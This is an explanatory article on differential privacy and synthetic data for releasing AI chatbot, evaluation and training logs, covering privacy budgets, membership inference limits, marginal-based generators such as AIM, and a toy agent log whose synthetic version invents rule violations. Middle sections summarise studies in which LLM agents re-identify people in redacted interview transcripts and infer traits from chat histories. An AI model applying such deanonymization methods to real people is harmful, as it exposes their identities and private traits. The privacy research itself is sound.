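# Differentially private synthetic data and the release of AI logs

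## What does a differentially private release promise, and which AI logs are at issue?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing information drawn from personal records. It limits how much any one person's data can change the publication, so that readers can learn about a population while learning very little about whether a given person's data was included. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (Ding, He and Zhu, 2026) lists the 2020 US census and several technology companies among its users.

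A common way to apply the standard is to publish synthetic data. The holder of the real records fits a statistical model to them, adding a measured amount of noise in the process, and publishes artificial records drawn from the model. AI developers hold huge numbers of sensitive records that outside researchers would like to study, including chatbot conversations, test transcripts and training logs.

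Suppose a developer wants outsiders to examine how people work through long tasks with its chatbot. It publishes a million synthetic conversations under a strong privacy guarantee. Their topics, lengths and share of complaints match those of the original conversations. A research group then trains its usual model on the release to predict whether a user's next request will succeed, but the model learns nothing.

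Something similar has happened with students' exercise records. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *PEARL*, studied knowledge tracing, the task of predicting from a student's past answers whether the next one will be right. Two standard models reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.61 when trained on real sequences, but exactly 0 when trained on synthetic ones. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each outcome equal weight. The result held across two datasets, two generators (the algorithms that produce the synthetic records), three levels of privacy and five random seeds.

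The models failed because both generators left out information they needed, and reducing the noise could not have fixed that. One generator recorded which skill a student practised at each step but not whether the student got the answer right. Meng and colleagues also ran it with no privacy protection, and the models still learned nothing. The other generator discarded the order of events. The usefulness of a private release depends on the task, however, and the generator that kept the order of skills did well on a different one. Models trained on its artificial clickstreams to predict who would drop out of an online course kept 92% of their real-data score even under the strictest privacy setting.

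### The definition

Let $M$ be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a release. Let $D$ and $D'$ be neighbouring datasets, which are identical except for the data of one unit (one person, say). The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible releases,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

$S$ can represent any outcome a person might worry about, such as a synthetic log that contains a conversation about a rare disease in a small town. The probability of that outcome with the person's data in the original log is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability without that data, plus δ. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped.

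The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) call values below ten reasonable and values under one strong in their survey of private synthetic data, *How to DP-fy Your Data*. Values near ten are hard to defend on the inequality alone, because a factor of 22,000 rules out very little. The defence has to be that real attacks are much less effective than the inequality allows.

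The slack δ needs to be very small. A procedure that publishes the complete record of one person chosen at random from $n$ satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but it clearly isn't private. Ponomareva and colleagues mention $1/n^{1.1}$ as a typical choice of δ, which is about three in a million for 100,000 units.

What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as one unit. The unit can be as small as a single event. Under *event-level privacy*, as defined by NIST, the US standards agency, two databases are neighbours when they differ in one event, such as a transaction or a row. For a chatbot log, the unit might be a message, a conversation, or everything one account ever typed. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a banking assistant. A customer's account number may appear in many conversations, so a guarantee that covers each conversation separately can leave the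 number exposed. They favour protecting whole users wherever possible. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (Rosenblatt, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical histories by treating a patient's entire table of events as the unit.

In real logs, the boundaries between units are less clear. One person may hold two accounts, a family may share one, and a group chat belongs to several people. Larger units also make it harder to produce a useful release. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the leading technique for text, which fine-tunes a language model under differential privacy, typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. A consumer product has that many users, but few datasets include that many hospitals or businesses.

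The same ε can stand for different guarantees, depending on how a paper defines "neighbouring" datasets. Ponomareva and colleagues let neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one unit, while Ding and colleagues let them differ by the replacement of one record. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so ε = 1 is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition.

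### Noise on a single count

Suppose 10,000 people used a chatbot last month and 1,300 of them asked about a certain medicine. Adding or removing one person changes that count by at most one. The developer can therefore publish the count plus a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution is symmetric around zero, and its density falls by a factor of $e$ for every 1/ε of distance from zero. At ε = 1, the random number is within 3 of zero 95% of the time, so the published figure might be 1,298 or 1,302. At ε = 0.1, it is within 30 of zero 95% of the time.

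This satisfies the definition because shifting the noise distribution by one changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The distribution is centered on 1,300, and would be centered on 1,299 if one of the askers had stayed away. Someone who sees 1,302 therefore can't tell with much confidence which of the two counts it came from.

The size of the noise does not depend on the number of people in the log. An error of 30 barely affects a count of 1,300 but makes a count of 4 useless. Counts of rare events lose the most accuracy. The method is meant to work this way, because one person makes a visible difference to a count of 4.

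Now suppose the developer counts conversations instead of people, but wants to protect people. One heavy user could have contributed hundreds of conversations, so the developer has to cap each person's contribution at, say, 50 and discard the rest. One person can then change the count by up to 50, so the noise has to be 50 times larger, and at ε = 1 the 95% range becomes plus or minus 150.

### What happens over many releases

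Privacy budgets add up across published counts, a property called composition. Two counts published at ε = 0.5 each use ε = 1 together, because the same person may have influenced both. If a developer splits a total budget of 1 evenly across 100 counts, each gets 0.01, and the 95% range on each count grows to plus or minus 300.

The simple sum overstates the damage when there are many small releases. A sharper theorem, advanced composition, gives $k$ repetitions of an (ε, δ) procedure a total budget of

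$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

at the price of a little extra slack δ′. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the plain sum is 10. With δ′ at one in a million the formula gives about 6.3.

There is also an exception for data that does not overlap. If a developer splits the log so that each unit's data falls in only one part, and runs a private procedure once on each part, the total privacy budget is only the largest budget used on any one part. Splitting a log by month does not help a person who used the chatbot every month, because that person's data appears in every part and the monthly budgets still add up.

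Anyone can sort, plot, model or resample a differentially private release indefinitely without weakening its guarantee, provided they never go back to the original data. This property is called post-processing. But if the private procedure failed to carry a pattern over into the release, no analysis of the release can recover it.

Under group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one unit becomes kε for someone who contributes $k$ units. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, someone with two accounts has an effective ε of 2 instead of 1, a mild loss. But if a log protects each conversation at ε = 1, someone with ten conversations has an effective ε of 10, and the slack grows from δ to $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. With δ at one in a million, ten conversations raise the slack to about 8%, so a conversation-level guarantee that looks strict can give a regular user very little protection.

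### The attacker's odds

Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can perform membership inference, which means using a release to try to tell whether a particular record or person was in the original data. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that guaranteeing (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to guaranteeing that no attacker can achieve a pair of error rates (false alarms and missed members) below a certain curve.

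One part of that curve is easy to use. *That which we call private* (2019) states it as a limit on the true-positive rate, the share of actual members whom the attacker correctly flags, in terms of the false-positive rate, the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly flags:

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

An attacker who accepts false alarms on 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1 with negligible δ. At ε = 5, the same bound is 148%, so it sets no limit. The full curve in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) adds a symmetric constraint that still applies at ε = 5, but it only limits the attacker to 99.3% of members.

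Researchers often boil an attack down to one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the attacker gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best possible AUC follows from the curve. When δ = 0, the most that the constraints permit is a pair of straight lines. The true-positive rate climbs with slope $e^{\varepsilon}$ until the false-positive rate reaches $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, and from there it climbs with slope $e^{-\varepsilon}$ to the corner where both rates are 1. The area underneath is

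$$\text{AUC}_{\max}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

| ε | Highest expected AUC (δ = 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 |

These are ceilings on the expected AUC, so an AUC measured on a small sample can exceed them by chance. The ε must also match the comparison the attacker is making. If the attacker must decide which of two people was in the data, the two possible datasets differ by replacing one person with the other, and an add-or-remove guarantee of ε becomes a guarantee of 2ε.

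The same expression appears in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022), where it is an upper limit on the attacker's accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct. The two measures differ, and they agree here only because the best permitted curve has a single corner. The paper also proves that the limit is tight, meaning that for every ε there is some private algorithm against which the best attacker reaches it exactly.

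Some algorithms leak far less. *TAMIS* (2025) reports attacks designed specifically for synthetic data, including attacks on MST, a generator that works from noisy frequency tables. At ε = 1, where the ceiling is 0.73, they reached an AUC of about 0.50 to 0.51. Even at ε = 1,000, where the ceiling is practically 1, one of the more successful set-ups reached only 0.72. Results like these make people comfortable with an ε of 5 or 10. They are weaker than a proof, because the next attack may be better and because an average over many records can hide a few unusual people who are easy to spot. The inequality holds for those people too, even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset.

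### Synthetic records and the order of events

Ponomareva and colleagues call it a common and dangerous misconception that synthetic data is private simply because it is artificial. A generative model can memorise real records and reproduce them. Synthetic data has a differential privacy guarantee only if the model was fitted in a differentially private way. The guarantee then extends to anything computed from the fitted model alone, a property called post-processing, so the holder can draw any number of records without weakening it.

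This explains much of the appeal of synthetic data. If a developer instead answers researchers' questions one at a time, each answer uses some of the privacy budget, someone has to track the total, and the developer has to stop answering when the budget runs out. A synthetic release uses the budget only once, and researchers don't have to specify their questions in advance. They can read the records, label them by hand, look for bugs and run their usual software. The developer can also withhold the fitted model or delete it, which leaves attackers less to probe.

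This freedom is more limited than it seems, because a generator can preserve only what somebody chose to measure. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a synthetic dataset has to serve unforeseen purposes, which makes it harder to build well than a private model for one purpose. Ding and colleagues cite a theoretical limit for records made of yes-or-no columns. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient private algorithm can produce synthetic records that accurately preserve the table for every pair of columns on every possible dataset. Real data is usually easier than this worst case, but preserving the tables for pairs of columns is a modest requirement.

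Such tables are called marginals. A marginal records the frequencies for one column, or for a small set of columns, and ignores all the others. Here is a made-up log of a coding agent, an AI system that works on software by taking actions one after another:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | ok |
| 2 | edit | ok |
| 3 | test | fail |
| 4 | edit | ok |
| 5 | test | pass |

The marginal for the action column is one search, two edits and two tests. The marginal for the result column is three "ok", one "fail" and one "pass". A two-column marginal for action and result would show that one test failed and the other passed.

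All of those tables stay the same if the step numbers are kept in place and everything else is shuffled, so that the run begins with the passing test, continues with an edit, the failing test and another edit, and ends with the search. In the original run, the agent saw a failure, changed the code and finished with a passing test, but in the shuffled run it started with working code, broke it and ended with a search. Sixty orderings of these five rows share the same action and result tables, so a researcher can't use those tables to tell whether the agent repairs its mistakes.

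The shuffle destroys sequential structure, which is how one step depends on earlier steps. A failed test may prompt an immediate edit, or an instruction at the start of a run may govern a decision two hundred steps later. Rosenblatt and colleagues score marginal fidelity and temporal integrity separately, and warn that a synthetic history can look plausible from each step to the next while making no sense as a whole. Their example is a release that mixes the histories of healthy adults with those of adults who need a great deal of care, producing a kind of patient that does not exist. Ponomareva and colleagues also warn that the standard quality scores are insufficient when the intended use depends on time order between rows.

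### Three kinds of AI log

**Usage logs** record real people's conversations or tasks with an AI system. A typical entry contains the user's messages, the system's replies, any uploaded files, the time and an account identifier. If the system can act on the user's behalf, the log also shows what it did in the user's email, code or calendar. Removing users' names does not make the logs anonymous, since what people write about themselves can identify them. The logs also contain information about people who never used the product, such as the colleague in a forwarded complaint or the child in a question about a rash. A per-account guarantee fully protects these people only if they each appear in just one account's data. If five relatives each discuss the same person's illness from their own accounts, group privacy applies, and the privacy budget for that fact is five times as large.

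An **evaluation transcript** is the step-by-step record of an AI system working on a test task. It contains the instructions, the system's written reasoning, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, the results of those calls, and the grade. Often no member of the public appears in it. A release is more likely to affect the people who wrote the task, the contractors who graded it, or a company whose code or documents served as test material. The developer may also want to keep test answers out of circulation or a dangerous technique unpublished. The natural unit to protect is therefore much less obvious than in a usage log. It could be one run, one task, one contractor or one organisation, and these choices give very different guarantees.

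**Training logs** are records made while a model is being trained, and they vary in how much they reveal about individuals. A loss curve, which tracks the model's prediction error during training, reduces thousands of examples to one number per step. It contains almost nothing about any individual, though it may reveal a good deal about the developer's methods. Human preference ratings can reveal far more about people. Each one records which of two answers a paid rater preferred, so a long series can expose that rater's opinions and working habits, and the prompts being rated may have come from users. Practice episodes, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, are much like evaluation transcripts, but they are ordered at two scales, because the steps within an episode follow one another and the episodes themselves come from a model that changes during training.

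## Why is it not enough to remove names from the logs?

A language model with web search can often identify people from conversation logs even after their names are removed, because they mention their jobs, projects and past in passing. Before sharing logs, developers usually delete names, contact details and other direct identifiers, and treat what remains as anonymous. This is much simpler than differential privacy, and it keeps the real conversations in their original order.

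### Finding the person behind a transcript

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the interviewees in the 125 interviews with scientists, each of whom had described a recent research project. A language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an AI agent then searched the web for matching publications. Li checked the seven most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

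Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interviewer had assured people in the larger, general-workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people in 33 of the same interviews with scientists. Their agent named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names correct. Neither team could be sure its identifications were right, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true identities.

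Lermen and colleagues studied 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which let the researchers check whether each identification was correct. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and asked an agent to name the person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. In a larger test, language models tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. They found the right account for 45% of the profiles, and 99% of the matches they made were correct. An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found the right account for 0.1%. Success rates would probably be lower for more careful users, because people who link their accounts in public are not trying to hide.

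The more text an attacker has from each user, the more users they can identify. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' posts in one film forum to the same users' posts in others. With the attack set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it identified 3% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A chatbot log that groups each user's conversations under a code number gives an attacker far more information than ten film mentions. The developer could remove the code numbers, but then nobody could study how people's use changes over time.

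Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most participants therefore stayed anonymous, at least against this attack. Wen and Li also built a test with known answers by having a language model write 822 interviews from public facts about real people, then removing the direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. The people in this test had promoted themselves on Reddit, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users.

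Wen and Li used standard software to mask any remaining names of people, places and organisations in 143 transcripts that at least one model had already solved. The software changed less than half a percent of the characters. The models' average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of the transcripts. A job description combined with a project and a time span can identify someone without any names.

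Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average to 34%, but it made the transcripts inaccurate. Several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Blocking web search would not solve the problem either, because three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the 822 people from memory.

### Inferring what users did not say

An attacker who can't identify a log's author may still infer things the author never stated. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them and filled in a survey about themselves. A language model, Llama 3.3, removed every message in which users explicitly described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then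 guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

The table gives weighted F1 scores. F1 combines the share of guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members that the guesses find. The weighted version averages the scores across groups, counting larger groups more.

| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
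|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The conventional classifier had learned from other users in the same study, while the language model had seen no labelled examples. Even so, its lead on age was tiny. On gender, it was right for 76% of users, but answering "male" every time would have been right for 66%.

The result for country is much stronger, but it may overstate how well country can be inferred after careful redaction. Many Brazilians can be identified because they write in Portuguese, and place names may have remained in the text. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, but in their methods section they describe that step as part of a separate audit.

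The model's errors followed stereotypes. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. In its written explanations, it associated programming, Linux and finance with men, technical skill with the West, fluent English with America and modern interests with youth. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but the errors are consistent with them. The model placed only about half of the Pakistani users in Pakistan, and when it named a country outside the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Redaction therefore still lets a model infer some users' traits correctly and mislabel others, and an advertiser or employer could act on either result.

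### What tool calls reveal

A developer might withhold the conversations and publish only the tool calls its agents made. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much personal information those calls reveal, using a benchmark called PrivacyTrace. They invented 1,000 people, each with 17 attributes such as citizenship, religion and name, and matched the group to population statistics. For each person, an agent used real online tools to carry out four tasks, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An attacking language model then saw the tool calls from one task, without the conversation, and had to guess all 17 attributes.

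The model guessed 26.25% of the attributes correctly, against 17.97% when it saw no calls. This is a modest gain of about 1.4 correct attributes per task. Three other models scored between 25% and 28%. Exact identifiers almost never leaked. Of 16,000 guesses at names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers, 35 were correct, and 34 of those were names. Linking a person's four tasks raised the overall score to 32.77%.

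Most of the leakage came from the arguments, which are the details the agent sends to a tool, such as a destination or a budget. With only the tools' names and descriptions and the order of the calls, the attacker scored 14.53%, which is worse than guessing blind. Adding the arguments raised the score to 27.71%, and adding the tools' replies instead raised it to 24.54%. Adding both gave a slightly lower score than adding the arguments alone, perhaps because replies list many options unrelated to the user.

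This is encouraging for research on the order of events, since the bare sequence of calls gave the attacker no useful help. But the evidence is limited, because the users were simulated and the attacker had no labelled sequences to learn from. A classifier trained on real users' sequences might find patterns that a language model misses.

### Why ordinary synthetic data is no cure

A developer who publishes artificial records instead of real ones, but without a formal privacy guarantee, can still expose real people. Wen and Li deliberately built artificial interviews that pointed to real people, and a generator that memorises real records can produce similar ones by accident.

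Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, measured this risk on tables of hospital and census records. They tested membership inference against one known record at a time, on generators fitted to 1,000 records. The attacker trains copies of the generator on similar data, some with the target's record and some without, and produces synthetic data from each. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart and applies it to the published release. The paper scores protection from 0, where the synthetic data protects the target no better than publishing the real data, to 1, where the attacker learns nothing.

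Randomly chosen people scored close to 1, but unusual people scored much lower. Of five hospital patients with rare features such as very high charges, four averaged below 0.8 under one version of the attack. One of the five scored almost exactly 0 when the generator was CTGAN, a popular neural network for making synthetic tables.

Stadler and colleagues then tried two generators with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The theory guaranteed scores of at least 0.89, yet two of the five unusual patients scored below 0.1. The software had read each column's range and categories from the real data, so a patient with an extreme bill visibly widened the range. After the researchers fixed this, most of the unusual patients got the promised protection. A privacy guarantee therefore can't be relied on if the code breaks its assumptions. NIST has published guidelines to help organisations judge vendors'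 claims, such as the claim that a product makes re-identification impossible.

The fix made the synthetic data less accurate, because someone now had to choose the ranges without looking at the real data. The average accommodation charge in the real records was around $10,000. With ranges chosen this way, even a generator without formal privacy produced an average above $200,000, and the private versions were further off.

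Results were less dramatic on a prediction task, in which models predicted a patient's mortality risk on a five-level scale. A model trained on 1,000 real records was 72% accurate, compared with 68% for ordinary synthetic data and 62% for private synthetic data at ε = 10. With 5,000 records, the ordinary and private versions were almost level at 69% and 68%. Much of the loss at this loose privacy setting therefore came from having little data.

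Stadler and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict which patterns a synthetic dataset will keep. One of their examples is a generator that draws every column independently, which should destroy any relation between columns. An attack that relied on such relations still lowered one person's protection score below 0.32.

The conclusion is a little too strong for generators that measure a fixed list of frequency tables, because the developer knows that the synthetic data will preserve those tables, apart from the added noise. Rare cases will still be lost, because a guarantee that hides one unusual patient also hides one unusual conversation, even if that conversation is what a safety researcher hoped to find.

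### What differential privacy prevents

Differential privacy protects a person's own record, but it does not stop others from learning about that person from everyone else's.

In another of Stadler and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew everything about a hospital patient except one fact and used the published data to infer it. When the missing fact was the length of stay, the attacker could look it up in the patient's row of the real data. Synthetic data prevented this almost completely. When the missing fact was race, the real data gave the attacker little extra help. For one patient examined closely, the attacker did nearly as well without the patient's record, because other patients' records contained the same pattern. Even a differentially private generator at ε = 0.1 could not reliably offer more protection.

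Supporters of differential privacy regard this limit as correct. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that if every new inference counted as a breach, the discovery that smoking causes cancer would count as one too. A group of experts defended the same view in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply to a working paper about the 2020 US census. Han and Wang are less comfortable with it, and argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that an accurate inference from other people's records can still disclose something private.

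The harm that worries Han and Wang is real. Suppose a private release of chatbot logs shows that people who ask which cheeses are pasteurised are often pregnant. An employer who overhears an employee asking this can infer that the employee may be pregnant, even if the employee has never used the chatbot. Protecting the employee's own data could not prevent this. The developer would have to leave the pattern out of the release, but researchers want the release for such patterns.

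The same distinction applies to the attacks on AI logs. With a strong guarantee for each user, outsiders would never see anyone's real history, so Zaman and Garimella's attack could not be run on a real user's messages. The model would still have the associations that the attack relies on, because it learned them in its original training and not from the 1,057 donors. An attacker who obtained messages in another way could still use the model to analyze them.

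Under differential privacy, a scientist's distinctive project would be about as likely to appear in the release whether or not the scientist had taken part. An agent might still match an artificial scientist to a real one, and differential privacy does not protect against that mistake. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes had the right name in their search results but gave a different answer, and 82% of those answers named a specific wrong person.

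## What is lost when a generator preserves only marginals?

A generator that works from marginal tables loses any dependence between events that the tables do not cover. It treats those events as unrelated, so a synthetic log can contain behaviour that never occurred in the real one, even if every table was exact. Privacy noise makes this worse by limiting how many tables the generator can use.

Ponomareva and colleagues report that this kind of generator still dominates private synthesis of tabular data. *AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) introduced a leading example, the Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), AIM and the related method PrivMRF produced the most useful data but were slow. *PRISMA* (2026) chose AIM for synthetic in-car telemetry because AIM had ranked first in a benchmark.

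### Select, measure, generate

The generator needs columns with a fixed list of possible values, so the developer first sorts numbers into ranges and shortens long lists of categories. One common method, which Chen and colleagues describe, merges all categories whose counts fall below three standard deviations of the noise. In an agent log, this step could merge a rarely used tool into "other" before the generator measures any relation between columns.

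The developer then supplies a *workload*, a list of the marginals that the synthetic data should preserve. AIM begins by measuring the single columns, which takes about 6% of the budget, and builds a model in which all columns are independent. After that it works in rounds. In each round it gives every candidate table $r$ a score:

$$q_r = w_r\Big(\lVert M_r(D)-M_r(\hat p)\rVert_1-\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma\, n_r\Big)$$

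Here $M_r(D)$ is the real table and $M_r(\hat p)$ is the current model's version of it. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all cells. The subtracted term is the total error expected from adding noise with standard deviation σ to the table's $n_r$ cells. AIM's score is therefore the expected improvement from measuring the table, multiplied by a weight $w_r$ for the table's relevance to the workload.

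AIM picks a table at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the table's score. Always picking the highest-scoring table could reveal something about the real data, because the scores are computed from it. The selection uses 10% of each round's privacy budget. The other 90% goes to measuring the chosen table, which means adding Gaussian noise to every cell.

Next, AIM refits its model with Private-PGM, a method from McKenna, Sheldon and Miklau (2019), *Graphical-model based estimation and inference for differential privacy*. Private-PGM looks for a probability distribution over complete records whose tables come as close as possible to the noisy ones. Many distributions usually fit equally well, and Private-PGM takes the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. That distribution has the form

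$$p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_{C}\theta_C(x_C)\Big),$$

with one term for each measured set of columns $C$. Two columns that never appear in the same table can be related only through other columns that link them. This is a sensible rule, because it avoids inventing patterns without evidence. But it treats a real pattern that nobody measured exactly like a pattern that does not exist.

When the privacy budget runs out, AIM samples synthetic records from the final model. Refitting the model and sampling from it use only the noisy tables, so they cause no further privacy loss.

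### Why small tables are cheap

Each person adds one to exactly one cell of a marginal, so AIM can measure a whole table with the same privacy budget as a single cell, however many columns the table has. But noise distorts large tables more, because they spread the same people over more cells. Suppose each column has ten possible values and the log covers 100,000 people. A one-column table has 10,000 people per cell on average, while a three-column table has 100, so the same noise is 100 times as large relative to the average count.

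To add up the cost of many tables, AIM uses a variant of the standard called zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose budget ρ converts into the usual ε and δ. A table with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ uses $1/(2\sigma^2)$ of the budget, and the costs of separate tables add up. If a generator splits ρ evenly over $k$ tables, each one needs noise of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\rho}} .$$

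With Gaussian noise, the noise on each table grows as the square root of the number of tables, so four times as many tables means twice the noise. If ε is instead split evenly over counts with Laplace noise, the noise grows in proportion to the number of counts. McKenna and colleagues roughly calculate that Gaussian noise becomes the better choice above about $\ln(1/\delta)+\varepsilon$ measurements, which is about 15 when ε = 1 and δ is one in a million.

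### Flattening a history into one row

These generators require one row per person, but a log has many. The usual solution is *flattening*, which puts a person's whole history into one wide row. Each attribute at each step gets its own column, so the action at step 1 is one column and the action at step 2 is another. Because each person then contributes only one row, the privacy guarantee covers their whole history.

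All rows must have the same width, so the developer pads short histories with blanks or drops them, and usually cuts long ones off. When McKenna and colleagues tested AIM on nearly a million sequences of visits to the MSNBC website, they kept only the first 16 entries of each. Rosenblatt and colleagues had hospital records with up to 50 sets of vital signs per patient. For the marginal-based generators, they dropped patients with fewer than ten sets and cut the rest to ten. Both teams discarded the later entries before adding any privacy noise.

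With 9 attributes and 10 steps, the flattened row has 90 columns. Rosenblatt and colleagues built one generator that measured all 90 single columns and 81 pairs, each pair joining an attribute at one step to the same attribute at the next. The 90 columns form 4,005 possible pairs and 117,480 possible triples. The table below shows what happens if the generator splits its budget evenly, at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. It again assumes ten values per column and 100,000 people.

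| Tables measured | Number of tables | Noise per cell (standard deviation) | Average people per cell in the largest tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single columns | 90 | 43 | 10,000 |
| Single columns and the 81 adjacent pairs | 171 | 59 | 1,000 |
| All pairs | 4,005 | 290 | 1,000 |
| All triples | 117,480 | 1,550 | 100 |

The privacy budget easily covers the adjacent pairs. Measuring all pairs is possible but noisy, and in the triples the noise is about 15 times the average count. Private-PGM can pool overlapping tables, which improves its estimates for the single columns and pairs inside the triples. Pooling helps little with a pattern that exists only among three columns together, because only one of the tables contains that pattern.

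AIM does better than an even split over all the triples because it measures only some tables, but its scoring rule still penalizes large ones. With 90 columns and the same budget, it starts with noise of about 180 per cell. The expected noise error on a three-column table is then about 145,000, while the largest error the current model could have on that table is 200,000, twice the number of people. Only an extreme three-way pattern would therefore earn a positive score. AIM halves the noise after a round that adds little to the model, which makes larger tables competitive again, but each measurement then uses four times as much of the privacy budget.

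Memory is also a limit. Rosenblatt and colleagues tried to add all 360 pairs of different attributes within the same step, but fitting the model exhausted their graphics processor's memory, so they used a random selection of up to 80. When measured tables overlap heavily, Private-PGM has to track many columns jointly, and ten columns with ten values each make ten billion combinations. AIM avoids this by rejecting any table that would push the model above a set size, 80 megabytes by default, even if the table would be informative.

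### A broken rule that never happened

A small example shows what the missing tables can do. Suppose each run of an AI agent consists of three yes-or-no facts:

- $X_1$ says whether the task forbids internet use.
- $X_2$ records a neutral step, such as whether the agent opened a certain file.
- $X_3$ says whether the agent goes online.

Half of the tasks forbid internet use, and the agent opens the file in half of its runs, regardless of the rule. It goes online exactly when the task allows it, so $X_3$ is always the opposite of $X_1$ and the log contains no violations.

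Now give a generator the exact tables, without noise, for each single column and for the adjacent pairs $(X_1,X_2)$ and $(X_2,X_3)$. Every single column is half yes and half no. In both pairs, all four combinations occur a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model is

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\frac{p(x_1,x_2)\,p(x_2,x_3)}{p(x_2)}=\frac{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14}{\tfrac12}=\frac18$$

for each of the eight possible runs, which means that the three facts are independent.

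| Task forbids internet | Agent goes online | Real runs | Synthetic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 50% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 0% | 25% |

A quarter of the synthetic runs contain a violation, and the agent appears to break the rule in half of the tasks that forbid internet use. A larger log or a looser privacy budget would not change these rates, because the tables are already exact.

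A better fitting method would not help either. The log of a different agent that goes online only when the task forbids it would produce exactly the same tables, so a generator fitted only to those tables cannot distinguish perfect obedience from constant violation.

In this case, measuring the pair $(X_1,X_3)$ as well fixes the problem. But some patterns do not show up in any pair. Suppose $X_2$ now records whether a later message confirms the original instruction (yes) or reverses it (no). An obedient agent goes online if the task forbade it and the message reversed this, or if the task allowed it and the message confirmed this. Then $X_3 = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$, which is yes when exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is yes.

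Each fact is still half yes and half no, and in all three pairs every combination occurs a quarter of the time. The rule appears only in the table of all three columns, so a generator that measured every pair perfectly would again make all eight runs equally likely, and the agent would disobey in half of them.

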